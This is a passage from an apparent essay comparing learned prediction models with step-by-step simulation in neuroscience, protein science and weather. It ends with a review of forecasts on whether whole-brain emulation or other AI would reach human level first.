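A neuron responds a little differently each time a mouse sees the same video, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore divide the network's correlation by an estimate of the highest one possible. If a perfect model would reach 0.5 and the network reaches 0.35, its score is 0.7. Squaring the score gives roughly the share of the predictable variation that the network accounts for, here about half. For the MICrONS mouse, networks trained on a single recording session had median scores of 0.48 to 0.65. With the shared core, the medians rose to between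 0.58 and 0.76.

Although the network trained only on natural videos, it also predicted responses to still images, moving dots and other artificial patterns. With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, it scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patches. A network without the shared core needed more than an hour of video to do as well. Many visual neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% with the strongest preference, the network's median error in predicting that angle was 4 degrees.

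Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined the network's internal units much as a physiologist would examine neurons, to find out whether it works like the mouse's visual system. The middle stage of the core was fairly similar to visual cortex. The early stage was unlike the retina and had a group of units, absent from the retina, that responded strongly to everything. The last stage fitted the recordings by combining many specialized features rather than by any biologically plausible mechanism. Bertram and colleagues call the network only a "partial digital twin".

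### A whole fish brain

The mouse model predicts responses to a video. In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) set the harder task of forecasting a whole brain's activity from its own recent activity. They recorded 71,721 neurons in a young zebrafish every 0.9 seconds for two hours while the fish saw nine kinds of visual display. A model receives either 4 or 256 time steps of activity and must predict the next 32, about half a minute. Its score is the average absolute error over all neurons.

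Most networks beat the simple baselines, but not always by much. One baseline repeats each neuron's average response to the display. With 4 steps of input, only 53 of 120 trained networks beat it at the end of the half minute. With 256 steps, a simple network that predicted each neuron only from that neuron's own past did about as well as networks that could use activity from the whole brain. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the larger networks failed to use the information in other neurons.

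AI systems that write and test many candidate programs have since improved on these results. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes one from Google whose best program beat all the original models when predicting more than one step ahead. *Aster* (2026) reports that another such system matched the best human-designed model at one step ahead, with an error of 0.0182, using 190 times less computation. Nobody knows how much lower the error could go, because some brain activity is random and some depends on smells, sounds and chemical signals that the experiment did not record.

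### Human brain scans

Researchers can't record most neurons in a living person, so they use functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen a few seconds after neurons become active. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network from Meta that predicts these scans from the film, sound and speech a person sees and hears. The network processes this material with existing AI models for text, video and audio, then learns to map those models' internal states to brain activity. It placed first among 263 teams in a 2025 contest to predict brain scans.

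*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents the second version, TRIBE v2. The researchers trained the network on scans from 25 people and tested it on scans from another 695, using more than 1,100 hours of scans in total. On the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the figure for a typical member of the group. This gap is less surprising because one person's scan contains noise and personal differences that a prediction of the average leaves out. After further training on up to an hour of one person's scans, the network predicted that person's brain responses two to four times better than a linear model trained on that person alone.

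The researchers also ran classic experiments on the network instead of on people. When they showed it faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted activity in the regions known to respond to each. In an outside test, *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) gave the network charts from an earlier scanning study. It got the direction of 11 of 14 effects right, mainly in visual regions. Guessing would get at least 11 right about 3% of the time if the effects were independent, which they probably aren't.

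Predicted scans can also fail to predict behaviour. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reduced TRIBE's predictions to one number per second, the overall strength of the brain's response, and found that it did not predict which parts of videos viewers replay. Real scans might have failed the same test, so the result is mainly evidence against using overall brain activity to measure viewers' interest.

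### What a wiring diagram adds

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a fly model that, unlike these networks, starts from a connectome. Its developers trained it to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neurons. Its neurons belong to 64 types, and neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a response speed. The untrained fly model by Shiu and colleagues uses the same strength for every synapse in the brain, but this model has a separate synapse strength for each pair of connected cell types. Training therefore sets 734 numbers, compared with well over a million if the wiring were unknown too.

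The researchers trained 50 versions of the network from different starting values, then compared the 10 best with 26 published studies of real neurons. Some neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known. The networks also identified the two main families of motion-detecting neurons.

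Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the method and found that the network needed both the detailed wiring and the training to predict neural activity well. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, it still predicted the brightness preferences, but predicted motion responses poorly. When they trained it on the task but specified only which cell types connect, not which individual neurons do, it predicted neural activity poorly.

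A trained network's success at a task is weak evidence that it uses the same mechanism as the brain. In one group of trained networks, a neuron type that detects upward motion in real flies also detected upward motion. In another group it detected downward motion, yet the average task error was only 0.4% higher (5.316 versus 5.297). A biologist who had measured that neuron type could rule out the second group, leaving networks that also model two of its input neuron types correctly.

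Knowing the wiring helps most when each neuron connects to few others, because fewer circuits can then do the same job. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring, but not its connection strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. The typical correlation between neurons in the original and the copy was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. When the copies were also given rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case.

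Nobody knows the full mechanism of a real brain, so it is hard to tell whether a model has found it. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) avoided this problem by using a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit of 36 units. An AI system searched for programs that predicted the circuit's activity under three kinds of visual motion. The best program had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods, but the programs that predicted best did much worse on a fourth kind of motion. The best program also included connections within one group of neurons that do not exist in the circuit, and it missed most of the inputs that drove those neurons.

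The researchers then gave the search a list of which connections exist, without their strengths. The best resulting program predicted the fourth kind of motion far better, and its error in the effective connections was more than 30 times smaller. The researchers also found that a correct model can score badly on forecasting. When they removed the visual input, the real circuit's predictions were worse than a forecast of no change, because its activity dies away without input. The same problem could affect tests like ZAPBench, where some of the inputs that drive the brain are unknown.

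The simulated fish is an easy case because every unit is visible and there is no measurement noise. Connectome models of real brains also have a limited record so far. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that most had predicted simple functions that biologists already understood from recordings.

### Predicting people's choices

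Centaur predicts behaviour directly, without modelling the brain. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), argues that psychology has too many models that each cover only one problem. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people make choices but not how they learn, plan or explore. To build Centaur, the team further trained Meta's language model Llama on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

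The team scored Centaur by the probability it gave to the choice each person made. For participants left out of its training data, that probability was typically about 64%, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did well when the team changed an experiment's cover story or added an option.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mental mechanisms and could probably fit any data with regular patterns, whether or not people produced the data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs could give the same score to a system that thinks and one that doesn't.

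Other researchers found cases where Centaur's behaviour is clearly not human. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people usually recall about seven digits, and it recalled 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur often kept predicting what the original participants had chosen, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the records than on understanding the task.

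Binz and colleagues also found that, after the extra training, Centaur's internal states predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. This is weak evidence that Centaur has human-like processes, because TRIBE predicts scans from the internal states of AI models that nobody trained to resemble a mind. Centaur is more convincing as a tool for finding gaps in psychological theories. Its developers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory did not, and used them to improve the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur.

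### Predicting a brain and reproducing it

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that people sometimes confuse networks trained on brain data with whole-brain simulations. A model that reproduced a brain's mechanism should still match the brain on new stimuli, after some of its neurons are switched off, and over long runs. The table compares the models on these tests.

| Model | New stimuli or tasks | Switching neurons off or on | Long runs |
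|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex (Wang and colleagues) | Good on several new kinds of stimulus | Impossible, as its neurons don't affect each other | Untested, as the video drives every response |
| Fish forecasts (ZAPBench) | On an unseen display, the best model's advantage lasted only one step | Untested | Half a minute |
| Fly visual system (Lappalainen and colleagues) | Good on flashes and moving edges after training on film | Possible, as its neurons drive each other | Tested on brief stimuli |
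| Human scans (TRIBE v2) | Good on many classic experiments | Impossible, as it has no neurons | Untested, as the film and sound drive every response |
| Human choices (Centaur) | Good on some, clearly wrong on others | Impossible, as it has no neurons | A single experiment |

Switching neurons off is the most revealing test, because a network can predict normal brain activity without capturing how neurons affect one another. The mouse model computes each neuron's response from the shared features, not from other modelled neurons, so deleting half of them would leave the rest unchanged, unlike in a real mouse. In 2025 Christos Sourmpis and colleagues fitted networks to recordings of mouse cortex, then tested them on experiments that used light to switch some neurons off. Generic networks predicted the effects poorly, and some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory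 neurons, improved the predictions. The untrained fly model by Shiu and colleagues has also passed such tests for feeding and grooming.

Long runs pose a different problem, because when a model takes its own output as input, the predicted activity can die out or run out of control. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) describes a network that avoided both when given only four seconds of activity. But keeping a forecast stable is much easier than keeping it accurate. Also, none of the models in the table forms lasting memories as it runs. Centaur can adapt to earlier choices within an experiment, but only because they are part of its input.

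### Supplying an emulation's missing numbers

The models without wiring compete with emulation only for uses that need only a prediction, such as choosing which images to show in an experiment, and they are already ahead there. The fly model by Lappalainen and colleagues is more useful for emulation because its training supplied numbers that no scan had measured. It is at most a partial emulation, since it covers only part of one sense and combines partial maps from different flies.

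Zanichelli and colleagues want to do this for whole brains by learning from small animals how structure determines function. Researchers would record and stimulate the neurons of a worm, a fly or a young fish, then map the wiring and key molecules of the same animal. A model trained on these data would learn to infer a neuron's functional parameters from its structure. Researchers could then apply the model to a scanned mouse brain.

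Some early evidence suggests that structure and function are related closely enough for emulation. Wang and colleagues used a neuron's 512 weights to predict which of 11 types it was, and were right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. However, they were inferring structure from function, while an emulation has to infer function from structure, and 32% is far from reliable. In the fly model, sharing constants within each cell type worked well, but when Lappalainen and colleagues merged the types into three groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions were about as poor as with random constants. A scan would therefore have to show each neuron's type fairly precisely.

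The ZAPBench fish should provide a better test. Researchers scanned its brain after the recordings, and it will be the first vertebrate with both a whole-brain activity recording and a connectome. In February 2026, Lueckmann and colleagues still described the connectome as forthcoming. Even when it is finished, the data will not include the stimulation experiments in the proposal, which help rule out mechanisms that fit normal activity but are wrong.

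## What decided the outcome in each case

Learned models lead in protein structure prediction and on most weather scores, while standard solvers still lead on simple fluid flows. The table compares seven cases on features that might explain the difference. "Steps" are the time steps a simulation takes to reach the answer people want.

| Case | Rules known well enough? | Steps to the answer | Examples | One agreed score? | Test cases like training cases? | Who leads now |
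|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Nearly, for small proteins | 5 × 10^11 if folding takes a millisecond | About 170,000 measured structures, billions of sequences | Yes, the CASP contest | Usually, but less so for antibodies | Learned models |
| Weather, ten days ahead | Yes for large-scale winds, roughly for clouds | 1,920 | Tens of thousands of six-hour changes | Nearly, but the reference data can change the ranking | Usually, but less so for the strongest storms | Learned models on most scores |
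| Protein motion | Nearly, but force fields disagree by about 1 kcal/mol | 5 × 10^10 to 5 × 10^12 | 200 milliseconds of simulation, 500,000 stability measurements | No | Often, but not for new drug complexes | Learned models for quick sampling, simulation for unfamiliar conditions |
| Quantum chemistry | Yes, but exact calculation is impractical | About a million per nanosecond of motion | Over 140 million DFT calculations | Partly, and mostly against other calculations | It varies, and strained structures cause errors | Learned force fields for long runs, quantum calculation for accuracy |
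| Simple fluid flows | Yes | About 1,000 | As many as researchers choose to simulate | No | Yes | Standard solvers |
| Cell responses | No | Unknown | 162 gene changes in an early test, 15,905 interventions for CellGemma | No, researchers dispute the scoring | Often not | Learned models, by a small margin and only recently |
| Brains | Partly | About 10,000 per second of activity | Minutes to hours of recordings per animal | No | Yes for similar stimuli, no after switching neurons off | Learned models for responses to stimuli, wiring-based models for switching neurons in flies |

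### Better accuracy or less computation

No single column explains which method leads. Scientists know the rules well for both fluids and weather, yet the solver won on fluids and lost its lead on weather. The number of steps doesn't explain the difference either, since a ten-day forecast takes only about twice as many steps as the small fluid problem.

The fluid-flow and weather cases differ in where the training data came from. On a textbook flow, a solver with a fine enough grid gives the correct answer to the equation, so a surrogate trained on its output can at best match it with less computation. Physical weather models make mistakes about clouds and storms. Learned weather models train on reanalysis, which comes from a physical model but has been repeatedly corrected with observations, so they can learn atmospheric behavior that the physical model would have got wrong.

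A learned model can therefore be more accurate than a simulation if its training examples contain information that the simulation lacks. This happened with weather and protein structure, where the examples were measurements. Learning can also save computation, as it does with BioEmu and the learned force fields, because a model is trained once and then used by many people. Both advantages are unlikely for simple fluid flows, because the solver is already accurate and fast.

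### Testing this on the failures

Both kinds of win also require examples similar to the cases to be predicted. The best evidence comes from comparisons in which little else changes. RNA obeys the same physics as proteins and is part of the same contest, but experimenters have measured far fewer RNA structures, and in 2024 learned methods usually did no better on RNA than classical ones. When researchers withheld strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, the network could no longer predict them.

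The cell models fit the pattern less well. CellGemma was trained on about 100 times as many interventions as the networks in the early test, and it predicted better than the average response, which had outperformed several of those networks. But it also had a different design and training goal, so the extra data may not fully explain the improvement. Cell models also had no accurate simulation to compete with. They were compared with the average response, which is hard to improve on when most interventions have similar effects.

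A network can sometimes perform well with fewer training examples than its developers used. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, describes experiments with OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2. About 170,000 structures were available for training, but OpenFold did about as well with 10,000. With 1,000 it was still slightly better than the first AlphaFold, the leading system of 2018. When its developers removed 95% of the known fold types from the training data, it performed about as well as the first AlphaFold.

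OpenFold could predict folds that were not in its training data, though less accurately. It still had related sequences for each protein, which probably explains much of its success. Antibodies lack a useful evolutionary record of this kind, and learned methods still struggle to predict how they bind.

An agreed score makes false claims of success harder to sustain, though it doesn't make a network more accurate. According to Nielsen, some researchers claimed in the 1990s to have largely solved protein structure prediction. But in CASP, a series of blind tests that began in 1994, the winners typically scored only 30 to 50 out of 100 even in the 2010s. McGreivy and Hakim recommend CASP as a model for other fields. They think a challenge should pose a valuable problem that standard methods can't solve or can solve only with great effort, and that its answers must be checkable. Simple fluid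 flows fail the first requirement. A score also has to measure the right thing. In the 2025 contest for cell models, teams could raise part of the public score just by scaling up their predictions.

### Why a shortcut can exist

A simulation usually computes far more detail than its users want. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path is chaotic and becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the pressure on the walls can be calculated almost exactly from just the number of molecules, the temperature and the volume of the room.

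The gap is also very large for proteins. A simulation with 10,000 atoms has 30,000 coordinates, so a millisecond run of 5 × 10^11 steps produces

30,000 × 5 × 10^11 = 1.5 × 10^16 numbers.

Describing the folded backbone of a 100-residue protein takes only about 200 numbers, two angles for each residue. The chain also reaches the same folded structure from nearly any unfolded shape. A ball dropped into a bowl behaves similarly. Its path depends on where it was dropped, but it always comes to rest at the bottom, and a person can find the bottom without calculating the path.

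Natural systems also occupy only a small fraction of their possible states. There are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible chains of 100 amino acids. Only a tiny share of them have ever arisen in nature, and evolution has tended to keep those that fold reliably. Many of these chains descend from common ancestors and share a shape. A network for natural proteins has to work only on this small set. In the atmosphere, the Earth's rotation keeps winds and pressures close to a balance, so most combinations of the two never occur. Richardson's hand-computed forecast failed because errors in his data upset that balance.

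These reasons don't apply to everything people might want to predict. A person's memories depend on what happened to that person, so a network would need information about that particular brain to predict them, however many other brains it had trained on.

### Computational irreducibility

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can work out what they will do with much less effort than running them step by step. His standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour from its old colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, but some produce patterns that look random however long they run.

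In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a network on 32 million examples of one automaton, then had it continue new examples. The network predicted the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly, and more training brought limited improvement. Another network he trained, on three bodies moving under gravity, also did well on simple paths and worse on complicated ones.

Wolfram argues that every irreducible process has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with little work, and he suspects that neural networks have found some in proteins. He also suggests that protein prediction looks successful partly because people care more about a protein's general shape than the exact position of every atom. That can't explain much of AlphaFold's 2020 result, because its typical backbone error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom.

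The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied to Wolfram's broader claim in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks directly. The new rule had to pass an exact test:

summary of (old rule run for N steps) = new rule run once on (summary of the start)

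Here N is the number of cells in a block. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation, so no general method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. A process can therefore be irreducible in detail and still predictable in summary. But they found no such rule for the other 16, which include rule 30, one of Wolfram's favourite examples. A predictable summary may also leave out what someone wants to know.

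Irreducibility is different from chaos. Chaos limits every method of weather forecasting, including simulation, because nobody knows the starting state exactly. In an irreducible system whose starting state is known exactly, simulation would work, but no faster method would.

Most of the successes in the table don't conflict with Wolfram's claim, because they predict a final state, an average or a short stretch of the future. The claim matters more for the exact swirls in a turbulent flow, the path a protein takes as it folds, or everything a particular brain does over a year. Even there, a learned model can proceed in steps. GraphCast forecasts ten days in 40 steps instead of 1,920, which saves a great deal of computation without jumping straight to day ten. Irreducibility would limit how much computation a learned model could save, but it would not mean that a brain simulation has to include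 every ion channel.

Nobody has proved that protein folding or the weather is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, and Wolfram admits that we mostly don't know which pockets of reducibility exist or whether neural networks can find them. His theory is therefore compatible with either outcome in every row of the table and does little to explain which approach won.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a different general rule from the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first, but progress later levelled off, and general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

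Protein folding and weather do not fit on his list as cases where human knowledge, here physics, lost to computation, because simulation also uses enormous amounts of computation and has benefited from it. Faster computers helped weather forecasts improve by about a day per decade, and Anton's special chips made it possible to watch proteins fold in simulation. Choosing whichever method could use the most computation would have meant choosing simulation.

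Simulation and learning differ in what extra computation can change. In a simulation, it allows longer runs, finer grids or more detailed equations, but running a force field for longer doesn't correct it. In the 2012 refinement study, long runs mostly moved protein models further from the true structure. In learning, computation adjusts the rule itself until it fits the examples. Sutton similarly writes that programs should search for good approximations themselves, instead of having people supply them.

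Sutton's games, such as chess, also have exact rules that a computer can apply in a tiny fraction of a second, an advantage that natural systems lack. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on playing out huge numbers of possible moves, a form of search that is close to simulation. Step-by-step calculation works very well under those conditions, but it did worse on proteins because the rules were approximate and there were too many steps.

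AlphaFold 2 also complicates Sutton's lesson, because its developers built in much knowledge about geometry and evolution. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that AlphaFold 2 does not derive structures from a compact theory of folding, so it isn't the kind of hand-built system that Sutton criticizes most. Sutton also accepts that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as that an object looks the same wherever it is in a picture. But AlphaFold 2's triangle updates and alignments go well beyond such assumptions, and removing components made it less accurate.

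In *SimpleFold* (2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple tested whether such components are necessary. Their network has no alignment, pair table or triangle updates, and uses only standard transformer blocks, the general-purpose design that language models use. It learns from randomly rotated examples that turning a protein doesn't change its shape. On a test set of 183 proteins, it averaged 80.2 out of 100 on GDT, compared with 84.4 for AlphaFold 2. On 70 harder proteins from the 2020 contest, it scored 63.9, compared with 78.3 for AlphaFold 2.

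Larger versions of SimpleFold did better, as Sutton would expect. The smallest, with 100 million parameters, scored 51.3 on the harder set. The largest, with 3 billion, also trained on over four times as many structures, so its size may not account for all of the gain. Nearly all of its roughly 9 million training structures were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and a similar network. It also used a language model already trained on protein sequences to encode each sequence. SimpleFold therefore shows that a plain network can learn much of what a specialized one has learned, but not that it could have done so from the measured structures without a specialized network's predictions.

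Sutton assumes that available computation keeps growing. In protein science, measured structures were the scarce resource, and built-in geometry let AlphaFold learn more from each one. This advantage has shrunk as predicted structures and sequences have accumulated, which fits Sutton's view that built-in knowledge helps most in the short run.

General-purpose AI models provide newer evidence for the lesson. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the start of a little-studied protein and had them predict the next amino acid. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled copies, a gap of 45 percentage points. The best open model built only for proteins had a gap of 32.5 points. Tu attributes the result to training on many protein sequences, because Claude, like a specialized model, did better on larger protein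 families. General training on text was apparently not enough, since other companies' leading language models showed almost no gap.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* also reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by these general-purpose models bind to their targets. But in the test by Zheng and colleagues, general models still scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins for which a search found no similar known structure. Specialized systems may not keep their lead on that task.

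### Selection, money and borrowed data

Protein structure and weather are famous because learning succeeded there, so anyone who starts from famous cases will overestimate how often it succeeds. McGreivy and Hakim's random sample contained 232 abstracts about learned equation solvers that reported positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy describes how this happens in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*. As a doctoral student, he tried a popular type of physics-informed network on simple plasma equations and mostly failed, but he presented the failure only as a poster at an obscure conference. It took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how such networks fail.

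Published successes can also be wrong. McGreivy cites a list of 648 papers, from 30 fields, that have data leakage. In this error, information about the test cases gets into the training data, which makes a network look better at new cases than it is.

Selection is a good reason to distrust a count of successes, but it can't explain the clearest ones, because neither CASP's contestants nor weather forecasters can choose the cases they are tested on. Researchers also move toward problems where learning works. McGreivy quotes Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research, as saying that he moved from solving equations with AI to working on weather and climate, which seemed more promising. Later successes in a field like weather therefore came partly from talented people going where the early results were good.

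Learning may also have won because it attracted more money and people. According to McGreivy, the share of scientific publications that used AI rose from 2% in 2015 to almost 8% in 2022, and scientists who use AI receive about three times as many citations on average. He suspects many scientists switch to AI because it helps their careers, and says higher salaries were part of the reason he did.

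Money and attention probably explain some of the speed of progress in learned methods, but simulation had plenty of support too. Governments have paid for weather supercomputers for decades, D. E. Shaw Research built its own machines for simulating proteins, and the Human Brain Project spent €607 million. Money and attention also didn't make learned methods better than standard solvers on simple fluid equations. The paper that introduced physics-informed networks has about 14,000 citations, but standard solvers still generally beat these networks at solving equations. More investment in force fields might have narrowed the gap on protein structure, but simulating a millisecond of folding would still have taken hundreds of billions of steps.

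The most serious objection is that learned models use what simulation and experiment have already produced. If each of the 170,000 protein structures had taken one person six months, they would represent 85,000 years of work. Learned weather models still need a physical model to produce their training data and usually each day's starting state. "Who leads" in the table therefore means which method best answers the next question given existing measurements and computations, not whether the learned model could have replaced the work that produced them.

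### A rule that fits the cases

A fairly narrow rule survives these objections. Learning is likely to beat step-by-step simulation at predicting a quantity when three things are true:

- There are many reliable examples of similar cases.
- The quantity doesn't depend much on the fine details of how the system gets there.
- The examples contain information that the simulation lacks, or the simulation takes so much computation that training soon pays for itself.

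The rule covers only prediction. A network can satisfy all of it without providing any explanation of how a protein folds or a brain produces its activity.

The rule comes from the cases in the table, so it naturally fits them and needs testing on new ones. RNA structure would be a good test. The rule implies that learned methods should pull ahead there once experiments or accurate simulations supply many more examples. If they pull ahead without those examples, for instance because a general model has learned enough chemistry from other sources, then the rule overstates the importance of similar examples.

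## Which path to advanced AI arrives first

Long before learned models overtook simulation in weather or protein science, forecasters were arguing about whether whole-brain emulation or *de novo AI* would come first. De novo AI is built and trained without copying a particular brain. "First" usually means first to reach human level, where a system can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Many forecasters also treat brain-inspired (or "neuromorphic") AI as a separate path, but strictly it is a kind of de novo AI, because it borrows some of the brain's general principles without copying a particular brain.

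### Hanson's case for emulation

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for emulation in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. Like the 2008 roadmap, he compares the mind to old software, which people can run on a new computer by emulating the old machine, without understanding the software. Engineers could similarly run a mind on a computer without a theory of intelligence, once they had good brain scans, good models of each type of brain cell and enough computing power. Hanson guessed that this would happen within about a century.

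To estimate how long AI built in the usual ways would take, Robin Hanson asked experienced researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human-level ability in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, so brain emulation could take a very long time and still arrive first.

Some readers replied that emulated researchers would then invent de novo AI almost immediately. Hanson answered by measuring AI progress in doublings of the world economy. The economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries of AI research correspond to 20 doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. An economy run by emulations might double every month, so de novo AI could follow in less than a year, though fast-running emulations would experience that period as ten centuries or more.

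In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explained why impressive new systems hadn't changed his mind. AI had gone through several booms, each with demonstrations that amazed people, and he thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was in line with earlier jumps. He also distrusted surveys in which researchers expected human-level AI within 40 or 50 years, because the answers were about twice as far off when surveys asked when most people would lose their jobs. Machines that can do everything more cheaply than people should take those jobs fairly soon after they arrive, so the two answers should be closer together.

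Hanson's later statements are more hedged. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives 2150 as his median date for human-level AI of any kind, and calls emulation "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first. The page is undated but discusses GPT-3 and DALL-E as current news, which suggests about 2022 or 2023. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that in 2024 he still expected emulations to come before other cheap human-level AI.

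The weak point in Hanson's argument is the advantage he gives to copying a brain because it needs no theory of intelligence. Training a language model doesn't need one either. Its developers need a network design, a training goal, and a great deal of text and computing power. The comparison therefore depends on which path's inputs are easier to get. Companies can buy computing power and collect text, but nobody can yet record most of the neurons in a mouse. Hanson's estimate of 200 to 400 years also came from a period when researchers designed much of each system by hand, and his method assumes that the pace stays the same.

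### Brain-inspired AI as a third path

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, agrees that emulation requires sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He still didn't expect it to come first. He thought researchers would be able to make crude copies with distorted, roughly human minds before they could copy a person accurately. Even before that, he thought, their work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", because a programmer can use a few of the brain's principles without getting all the biological details right.

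According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the book says the technologies for emulation could be ready by very roughly the middle of the century. Bostrom also said that emulation would give more warning, because several necessary technologies didn't exist and it could not arrive within about 15 years, whereas someone might conceivably find the right program for de novo AI at any time. *Intelligence explosion analysis draft 2 snippet 1* similarly argues that emulation is easier to predict because it is largely an engineering problem. One reader objected that only the latest likely date can be predicted this way, since a new technique could always bring the earliest one forward.

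The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a two-day workshop on these questions after its 2011 Singularity Summit. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 report on the workshop is the source of the estimate that brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before whole-brain emulation. The estimate was based on informal judgments, and Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in how the organisers had gathered them.

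One critic objected that simulated neurons are only components, like transistors, and that having them doesn't tell anyone how to build a mind. Defenders replied that evolution had already adapted neurons for intelligence, and that researchers would have a working example to imitate. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had produced the 2008 roadmap, also disagreed. One of them reported that the people who knew the most neurobiology generally thought it would be harder to get brain-inspired AI out of a partial emulation than those who knew the least did.

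If the workshop was right, it would be hard to make emulation come first by funding it. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon lists computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three main inputs to emulation. All three also speed up brain-like AI.

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) sets out what each path needs. De novo AI, in Eth's narrower sense that excludes brain-inspired AI, needs only better hardware and better AI research. Progress in each helps the other, since faster computers let researchers test more algorithms and better algorithms can design faster chips. Brain-inspired AI needs hardware and a conceptual understanding of the brain. Emulation needs more hardware, detailed knowledge of the brain's parts and, Eth argues, probes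 small enough to record activity inside synapses in a living brain. Eth wanted emulation to come first for safety reasons, but he also gave it the longest list of requirements.

Most AI researchers seem to have agreed that emulation was an unlikely route. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, allowing more than one choice. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors chose emulation, but 46% of those from conferences on general AI did.

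AISafety.info supports the workshop's view with an analogy to flight. In the analogy, anyone in 1900 who had nearly finished a mechanical bird would have learned enough about flight to build a much simpler fixed-wing aeroplane first. Hanson disagreed that copying would teach people so much. He compared a scanned brain to another programmer's tangled code, and doubted that inspecting it would even double the speed of AI research.

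Language models overtook brain emulation before this disagreement was settled. They are neural networks, an idea that came from biology in the 1940s, and developers train them partly by reward, which Bostrom says is also how the brain learns. But little in their design came from brain scans. The workshop was right that something else would come before emulation, though the spill-over it expected from emulation research played little part.

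### Copying a machine without understanding it

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI and how to make it safe, rejects Hanson's main premise, arguing that emulating a machine without understanding it is impractical even when the machine is very simple. By his account, the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it simulates each transistor in the game's circuits. Emulators of old games run quickly because programmers worked out the logic of the circuits and reproduced that instead. If the same is true of the brain, researchers will have to understand its algorithms before they can run a copy at a useful speed, and by then they could build a brain-like AI without copying anyone's brain.

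Another old chip, the Apple II's MOS 6502 processor, gives some support to both Hanson and Byrnes. Hobbyists photographed it through a microscope and simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors. The simulation ran real Atari games, although its makers needed to know only how transistors work and how these were connected. So copying without understanding is possible, as Hanson says, but it takes far more computation than an ordinary emulator, as Byrnes says.

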